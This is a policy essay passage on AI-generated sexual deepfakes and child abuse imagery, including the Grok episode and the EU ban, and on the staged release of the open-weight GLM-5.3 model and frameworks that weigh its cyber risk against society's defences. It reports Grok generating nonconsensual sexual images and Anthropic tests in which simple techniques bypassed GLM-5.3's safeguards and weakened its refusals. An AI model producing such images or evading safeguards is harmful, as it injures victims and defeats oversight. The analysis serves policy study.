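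Software for finding copies has the same weakness. Platforms keep a list of hashes of known abuse images and check new uploads against it. The method has removed a great deal of recirculated material, and Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, has extended it to more sites, according to the IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*. But a newly generated image isn't on the list until somebody finds and reports it.

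Report Remove, a British service that gets intimate images of under-18s taken down, received 397 reports in 2025 in which the child believed at least some of the imagery was faked. It received 420 in the first half of 2026, according to the IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). Some of the increase may be due to more people knowing about the service.

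People who use open models at home can be prosecuted if the police can identify them. In February 2025 a Europol operation led to 25 arrests in 19 countries, mostly of people linked to one group that distributed AI-made child abuse images. Britain has also made it illegal to adapt an AI model to generate such images or to supply a model adapted for that purpose, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. This gives police a reason to act before an offender has shared any images. The IWF says AI-generated child abuse images are still legal in some EU countries.

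### Grok and the return of restriction

The largest scandal over fake sexual images came from Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on its own servers, so xAI could have prevented it. In late December 2025, X, the social network Musk also owns, added a button that let users have Grok alter pictures other people had posted. Users told Grok to put women into bikinis or see-through clothes, and it posted the results in public replies.

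The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images and could not tell how many showed real people who had not consented. Even a small fraction of that total would be far more than one person could make at home in the same time.

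Within days, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok and Ofcom opened an investigation. The European Commission followed later in January. X first limited public image requests to paying customers. The Independent's *Criminals using AI to create ‘frightening’ number of child sexual abuse videos* (2026) reports that X then said it would stop Grok "editing images of people in revealing clothes". X also said it would block similar images of real people in countries where they are illegal.

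The new limits worked poorly at first. Reuters reporters gave Grok photographs of themselves and colleagues and asked for sexualised versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in one round of tests and 29 of 43 in another. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or very similar requests. A company can therefore restrict its own hosted service effectively if it wants to, regardless of what open models allow.

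The Grok case also shows how much convenience matters. Anyone willing to install an open model could already have made these pictures, but far more people made them once a popular site had a button for it. The images also went straight to an audience that often included the victim.

Campaigners and prosecutors had meanwhile begun to pursue tools made for creating fake nude images of people. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 large "nudify" websites in 2024, and by the following summer about ten had gone offline or blocked Californian users. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could digitally undress people, and both companies then removed many of them.

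### The European ban

The EU agreed to its ban on 7 May 2026 as part of amendments to its AI Act. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, told Entrevue (*Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026) that he had wanted to ban the technology instead of reprimanding platforms. When the ban took effect on 2 December, Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said that removing such content after the harm, or disclosing its origin, was not nearly enough (quoted in the Romanian report *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală*).

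The ban covers AI systems that generate child abuse material, or realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without explicit consent. As Jarovsky sets out, it applies to a provider in either of these cases:

- generating such material is what the system is for;
- the system can foreseeably and repeatedly generate it without significant technical modification, and the provider has not built in adequate safeguards.

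A business or other organisation that uses a system breaks the rule only if it uses it to make the banned material. The AI Act generally does not cover private, non-professional use, so a teenager who alters a classmate's photograph falls under national criminal law. Under an EU directive, member states must by June 2027 make it a crime to share such images when doing so is likely to cause serious harm.

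The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. A nudify site with a turnover of €2 million would face a fine of at most €140,000. That may not deter an operator who can reopen under another name, so an order to stop trading in the EU may matter more for such sites. The fine does give a large company such as xAI a strong reason to test its safeguards.

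Enforcement of the EU's ban on sexualized deepfakes started badly. Agora Digitale Transformation, a German think tank, found that nine of the EU's ten most popular nudify sites were still accessible on the first day, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which relays a Politico report. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed the national authorities meant to enforce the AI Act, 15 months after the deadline, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. One day is too short a time to judge a law, but sites based abroad have little reason to close voluntarily.

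The Commission has also put pressure on the companies that bring users to these tools. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services. Most users of a nudify app probably find it through an app store, a search or an advertisement, and pay by card. The companies that run these services are few and easy to identify, and they can't ignore European law.

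Some campaigners think the ban places too much of a burden on victims. Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026) quotes the digital rights advocate Belén Luna Sanz, who objects that a victim has to be identifiable from a name, face or other characteristic. The researcher Silvia Semenzin argues in the same article that whoever makes or shares an image should have to prove consent.

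How the ban applies to open models is less clear. The AI Act exempts much free and open-source software, but not from its prohibitions. A developer who now released an image generator with a filter that users could switch off in seconds would have trouble showing that its safeguards were adequate. The developer would have a better defence if it had filtered the training data so thoroughly that users had to retrain the model to produce banned images. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

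The ban cannot remove the copies of old models that people already have. Skilled offenders on private forums, who make some of the worst material, can keep using and improving them. The ban should do more to stop casual users, who need someone else to package the model as an app. Since a large share of victims are women and girls targeted by people they know, stopping casual users would still prevent much harm.

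Safer new models would add to this, although the old ones would remain available. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio et al.) describes the science of preventing this abuse as comparatively mature, and says the main obstacles are adoption, common standards and safeguards that users can't easily remove. One preventive measure is to filter abuse images out of training data. In December 2023, Stanford researchers found more than 1,000 confirmed abuse images among the links in LAION-5B, the collection from which Stability AI had drawn its training data. Removing them before 2022 would have been much easier than controlling the models afterwards.

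### What carries over to biology and cyberattacks

Legislators were much slower than the technology:

| Response | Time after Stable Diffusion's release |
|---|---|
| US law makes publishing fake intimate images a federal crime | 2 years, 9 months |
| American platforms have to remove them on request | 3 years, 9 months |
| The EU bans tools that generate them | 4 years, 3 months |

Restricting access for four to seven months, the current lag for hacking, would not have covered any of these delays. Governments had some warning from DeepNude, which showed in 2019 how people would use the technology. Governments that wait for demonstrated harm in biology or cybersecurity could easily lose several years in the same way.

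Filters and watermarks also fail on open-weight models that write exploits or answer questions about viruses. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data would be harder to undo. Users of image models did retrain them to restore what Stability AI had removed, but they could check the results by looking at the images. Someone who restored a model's knowledge of virology would find it much harder to tell whether its answers were right.

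Hardening is more feasible in cybersecurity because a patch can stop an exploit, while no equivalent fix protects people from fake intimate images. For most software, hardening's poor results against these images are therefore a weak argument for restricting access. The comparison fits old industrial controllers better, because their owners often have no patch to install.

An image generator produces the harmful image itself in seconds, but someone using a biology model still needs laboratory skill and a DNA supplier willing to fill the order. Releasing a biology model should therefore lead to far fewer successful attacks than releasing an image model did.

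Society could observe the damage from image generators and respond to it. People made millions of abusive images, victims came forward, and legislators corrected some of their mistakes, but the victims suffered terribly. With a contagious pathogen, the first successful attack might kill more people than any later law could save. The slow return to restriction after 2022 is a poor model for pathogens, because a ban passed four years after the weights became public would leave attackers with their copies.

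## The staged release of GLM-5.3: counting society's defences in release decisions

In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.AI held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks because the model had become good at hacking. Three months later Z.AI helped write a framework for such decisions. Under the framework, a developer should compare a model's dangers with society's ability to absorb the harm, so strong enough defences could justify a release that would otherwise be too risky.

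### Two weeks in August

Z.AI launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The company made it by giving the base model behind GLM-5.2 more post-training, in which a model that has already learned from a large body of text practises particular tasks. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.AI writes that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected" as this training increased. Part of the improvement was intended, since Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. According to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.AI was surprised by how much better the model became at turning those flaws into attacks.

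Accounts differ on who got access first. Tse and colleagues, three of whom work for Z.AI, write that vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access, including through an API, which lets customers' programs use the model on Z.AI's servers. It published the weights last, after its safety evaluations. But SemiAnalysis lists the API and a subscription service among the initial ways to use GLM-5.3, and SiliconANGLE reported that subscribers had it at launch. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names Tsinghua University and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab among the outside testers. If these testers had the model before 14 August, both accounts could be right.

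Paying customers could therefore use GLM-5.3 while its weights were still secret, for as little as $18 a month. The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports that Z.AI screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained it to refuse malicious tasks. The company reserved the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. Withholding the weights mainly delayed people who wanted to alter the model or run it unobserved.

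A smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, seems to have been released without even that delay. DeepLearning.AI describes its weights as already public when the full model's weights were still to be released. Anthropic later gave Flash public information about two known flaws, one in the Chrome browser, and the model combined them into a working exploit. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that this took 20 minutes of a person's attention and $20.40 of computing.

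Two weeks was also too short for most fixes, which usually take months to reach users. By the launch, Z.AI and its partners had used GLM models to find 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that 53 of these were public, while Z.AI kept the rest secret and notified the projects. Once the weights were out, anyone with suitable machines could search the same projects for the remaining flaws.

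The delay gave Z.AI time to test and strengthen its safeguards, but the model card lists capability scores and no safety scores, so outsiders can't tell what changed. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's later tests, fairly simple techniques got past the safeguards, and Anthropic could weaken the model's refusals while keeping most of its normal abilities. Anthropic sells competing models, but Z.AI itself had acknowledged in August that it could not control how people would modify or use the published weights.

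IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* reports that the licence also requires some companies hosting the model for others to pass a security review by Z.AI if their revenue exceeds a set amount. This may make large hosting companies more careful, but a criminal running a private copy has no reason to ask for a review. At one point the model's download page showed about 410,000 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions, which run on cheaper machines. The number of users is probably much smaller, since automated systems often download the same files repeatedly.

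Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had previously cited safety publicly as a reason for delaying open weights. Concordia AI later wrote the framework with Z.AI, so he had a stake in the matter. The delay was still a real change for a company that competes by giving its models away. DeepLearning.AI contrasts the delay with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which continue to require customers to register for their most capable hacking models.

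### How much risk a society can absorb

In the framework of November 2026, Tse and colleagues use four factors to judge the risk from an open-weight model:

- The deployment environment is where people use the model, for what, and under which rules and oversight.
- The threat source is whoever or whatever could cause harm. It includes attackers of every skill level, as well as human error and faults in the model.
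- The enabling capability is what the model can do without safeguards.
- Societal resilience is a society's capacity to withstand and recover from the harm.

The first three factors determine how much risk a release creates, and resilience determines how much of that risk a society can absorb. A model crosses the threshold when the risk exceeds that amount. Tse and colleagues ask for one overall judgement instead of a separate test for each factor, and they give no units or formula. Two careful people who agree on all the evidence could therefore still reach different decisions about the release.

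Publishing the weights increases the risk even when the model's abilities stay the same, because the developer cannot give a hospital's security team access without also giving it to ransomware gangs. Tse and colleagues therefore tolerate less hacking ability in open-weight models than in models offered through a monitored service. They also want developers to measure what a well-resourced attacker could make the model do by retraining it, because tests of the model as released show only the least it can do.

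The limit also depends on the society. Suppose a model can write exploits for flaws that software makers have just fixed. It would do little damage in a country where nearly every computer updates automatically within days, but much more in one where hospitals take months to install a patch. Tse and colleagues accept that the same model could be below the threshold in the first country and above it in the second.

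Open weights can also raise resilience. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to investigate July's break-in by OpenAI's agents. Tse and colleagues say openness may help defenders respond faster and depend less on a few providers. They add that openness lowers the overall risk only if defences improve and spread faster than the models' abilities reach attackers.

The judgement puts a model into one of three zones:

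| Zone | Risk | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | broadly acceptable, even from versions that others have altered | publish the weights with documentation, and watch for reports of harm |
| Yellow | tolerable only with extra protection | widen access in stages, admit vetted researchers, or host the model while deciding about the weights |
| Red | unacceptable, because the model crosses a limit for a danger such as hacking or biological weapons | suspend or postpone the release and reassess |

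The yellow zone is hard to apply to open weights, because publishing the weights removes most of the protection the zone relies on. Developers should therefore publish a yellow model only if something has moved it into the green zone, such as a safeguard that survives retraining or a better defence outside the model. Tse and colleagues use GLM-5.3 to illustrate a staged release, but they don't report which zone it was in at launch or what had changed two weeks later. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, they can offer only measures outside the model.

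Z.AI helped write the framework, which is a reason for caution because the company benefits from publishing weights and the rules leave the judgement to developers. But the framework sets stricter limits for open models than for closed ones and acknowledges that a few steps of retraining can remove most current safeguards, so it is not simply a defence of Z.AI's business.

### Measuring resilience in Australia

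A threshold that depends on resilience requires a way to measure resilience. Gandhi and colleagues' Societal Capacity Assessment Framework divides the problem into three parts. Vulnerability consists of the background conditions that make a society easier to harm. Coping capacity consists of the resources a society can use to respond and recover immediately after an attack. Adaptive capacity consists of policies and other measures that reduce the danger over the following years.

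None of the three can be observed directly, so Gandhi and colleagues look for indicators in public data. The table shows some of the cyber results from their trial on Australia.

| Part | Examples of indicators | Australian data |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | reliance on digital services, frequency of attacks | 97 percent of people online; attacks on 30.5 percent of businesses with ten or more employees, against an average of 19.5 percent in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries |
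| Coping capacity | emergency response, security professionals, how widely people install patches | a national response centre open at all hours; 1.8 million software developers on GitHub |
| Adaptive capacity | security standards, training, safer software design | 70 percent of businesses reported preventive measures; 15 percent of government bodies met the required practices in 2024 |

Some of these figures are poor substitutes for what an AI developer would need to know. Gandhi and colleagues use developers on the code-sharing site GitHub to estimate the supply of security professionals, although most programmers don't work in security. They list patching among their indicators but give no Australian figure for it, even though WannaCry and Project Glasswing both suggest it is one of the most important things to measure.

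International rankings can mislead too. The International Telecommunication Union put Australia in its top tier for cybersecurity in 2024, when only 15 percent of the country's government bodies had the required practices in place. Countries get credit in the ranking for laws, agencies and strategies, which they can have without following their own rules.

Biological data were easier to find because the Global Health Security Index publishes detailed scores, but those scores dated from 2021. There was little local evidence. In one survey of six Queensland hospitals, two had trained staff for a chemical or biological attack in the previous year. Australia could use the results to see what to improve, but without an overall score or an agreed standard of readiness, a developer could not use them to decide whether to publish a model.

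They suggest that a developer could use such assessments to decide where a model should refuse more requests, such as in countries with weak cyber defences. A developer can do this with a hosted service but not with downloaded weights. Even with a hosted service, the user's location is often the wrong thing to check, because an attacker in a well-defended country can break into a hospital in a poorly defended one.

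### Why an average misleads

Suppose that publishing a model leads to ten attempted attacks in each of three countries with very different defences.

| Country | Attempts | Share stopped | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 90% | 1 |
| B | 10 | 60% | 4 |
| C | 10 | 10% | 9 |
| Total | 30 | 53% | 14 |

The defences stop 53 percent of attempts on average, but no country has that exact rate. Nine of the 14 successful attacks happen in country C. A developer in country A that looked only at its own country would expect one success in ten attempts and might consider the model safe to publish.

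The table also shows where extra protection would help most. Raising country C's defences to the level of country B's would prevent five successful attacks, while perfecting country A's would prevent one.

Weak defences do even more harm when attackers only want money, because these attackers can choose their victims. If all 30 attempts moved to country C, 27 would succeed. An attacker with a grudge against country A has less reason to move. Location matters less for a contagious pathogen, because an outbreak that starts in country C can reach country A even if A screens its own DNA orders.

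Tse and colleagues refer to the resilience of "the receiving society" as if each release had only one. Weights reach every society at once, so a developer has to decide whose defences count. If it required adequate protection in every country, the least prepared one would in effect veto each release, even though that country might have much to gain from a free model that people can adapt to a local language. A limit on the total number of successful attacks worldwide would avoid the veto, but a limit of 15 would allow the release in the example even though country C would suffer most of the harm.

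### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Developers can also defend a release by arguing that attackers already have something as good. Marginal risk depends heavily on what the developer compares the new model with. Z.AI's own tests, which nobody had independently verified at launch, show how much the choice can matter:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
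| CyberGym: finding known flaws | 77.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: developing exploits | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym: attack tasks solved in six hours, out of 869 | 39 | 70 | 130 | 247 |

For a criminal who has been relying on downloaded models, the relevant comparison is with Kimi K3, an open-weight model. GLM-5.3 solved nearly twice as many attack tasks as Kimi K3. GLM-5.3 seems to add little danger compared with Mythos 5, but most attackers can't use Mythos 5 because Anthropic gives it only to vetted users.

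Tse and colleagues recognise this in principle, since they call the added risk minimal when a capability is already cheap and accessible elsewhere. But they base the amount of testing on a comparison with the best closed models. They propose the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit for a release that exceeds those models, standard tests for one that matches them, and only simple checks for one well below them. GLM-5.3 could therefore get less scrutiny on exploit development because it trailed Mythos 5, even though it scored higher than any other open-weight model Z.AI tested.

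Earlier open-weight models can also be a poor guide to what the next one can do. DeepLearning.AI suggested in August that the alarm about GLM-5.3 might be exaggerated, partly because Kimi K3 had failed to run code of its choosing in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The best closed models had done so in an average of 20 tasks. GLM-5.3 later built working exploits in Anthropic's tests.

Small increases can add up if the baseline moves with each release. Suppose developers may publish any model that raises the number of successful attacks by less than 10 percent, and each new model raises it by 8 percent. Every model passes, but after nine releases the number of successful attacks has doubled. Tse and colleagues warn about this and recommend periodic reviews of the cumulative trend. A fixed baseline would be stricter, because developers would have to count the whole increase since a chosen date.

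The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses the tools of 2021 as a fixed baseline of this kind. But it lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm this, announce the change and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the other developer's.

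Other companies have had similar provisions. Anthropic's October 2024 policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a competitor had passed the same danger threshold without them, because Anthropic's contribution to the risk would then be small. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its measures would protect society only if other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's framework of the same month reserved its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and applying that test also requires comparing a model with what is already available.

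All four provisions make a company's caution depend partly on its competitors, so a single careless release can weaken several companies' safeguards. The provisions don't specify how much credit a developer may take for outside defences such as DNA screening or fast patching. Those defences still affect the results indirectly, because estimating whether a novice could complete an attack requires assumptions about the obstacles. Gandhi and colleagues criticise developers' risk assessments for relying too narrowly on tests of the model. Tse and colleagues go further than the four companies' provisions by making society's resilience an explicit part of the threshold.

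No common standard exists to settle these differences. Özcan and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that one company could freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. They also noted that Meta had released its most advanced open-weight models without publishing an assessment under its own framework.

### Whether defences should count

The best reason to count defences is that the harm depends on them. An exploit can do no damage once every user has patched the flaw it targets, and a rule that ignored defences would sometimes block a useful model for no benefit. Every estimate of harm also includes assumptions about defences, and it is better to state them so that outsiders can check, for example, whether DNA suppliers catch as many dangerous orders as the developer assumed.

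Counting defences in release decisions could also raise money for them. Hospitals and volunteer maintainers now have to deal with the consequences of a release, while the developer gets the revenue or the users. If a company could publish a valuable model only after water utilities had secured their controllers, it would have a reason to help pay for that work. Z.AI has started an "Open Source Shield" programme to check selected open-source projects, and Anthropic has funded similar work, though neither made a release conditional on the results.

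Without such a condition, the incentive can work the other way. A developer that counts defences it did not pay for when deciding whether to release a model may cancel out the safety they were meant to provide. Suppose a government spends $1 billion on screening and halves an attacker's chance of success. If a developer then publishes a model that doubles the chance, the public has paid for the screening and is no safer than before. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) discusses the related objection that talk of resilience can make a technology seem inevitable and leave everyone else to adjust to it.

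In response, Simons and colleagues reverse the Australian method by assessing what a company adds to a society's resilience, using Microsoft's public documents on AI agents as a trial. A company increases vulnerability by spreading a product into essential services, and strengthens coping capacity by giving customers tools to detect failures and recover from them. A developer's framework could use the same distinction and give a company credit only for defences it had built or financed. This would be fairer, but it would not make the estimate of harm more accurate, because a patch stops an exploit regardless of who paid for it.

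The objection that release is permanent is harder to answer. Tse and colleagues assess resilience at the time of release, but the weights stay public after defences change. Agencies such as CISA lose staff and stockpiles expire, while attackers learn to get more from models they already have. A society with strong defences is especially sensitive to such losses. If country A went from stopping 90 percent of attacks to stopping 80 percent, twice as many would succeed.

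These objections don't justify ignoring defences altogether, but they do justify conditions on when a developer may rely on them:

- The defence is already working, and independent testers have tried to defeat it with the model in question.
- It protects the places attackers are most likely to choose, including poorly defended countries.
- Someone has committed money to maintain it, and the release would still be tolerable if part of it failed.
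- The developer measures the added risk from a fixed date and includes earlier releases.
- The developer publishes the assessment, leaving out details that would help attackers.

The first condition would have been hard to meet for GLM-5.3. Z.AI could have kept the weights private until maintainers had fixed most of the serious flaws its testers had found and users had installed the fixes. It could still have offered the model through its own service in the meantime, so most defenders would have lost little. But at the pace of repair in Project Glasswing, waiting for every project could have taken years. A more realistic condition would have covered only the most widely used projects, with Z.AI paying people to write the patches.

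A longer delay might also have been pointless if another developer was about to publish an equally capable model, but in Z.AI's own tests, GLM-5.3 was well ahead of other open-weight models at developing exploits. Until another one caught up, Z.AI largely decided when attackers without access to the best closed models would get this ability.

Hardly any current defence would meet the conditions for a model that could help someone make a contagious pathogen. DNA screening comes closest because testers can place dangerous orders and count how many suppliers refuse them. But country C may have suppliers that do not screen, and a single successful order could be enough. A developer could reasonably rely on screening to some extent when deciding whom to admit to a hosted biology model, which it can still withdraw. It should rely on screening much less when deciding whether to publish the model's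 weights.
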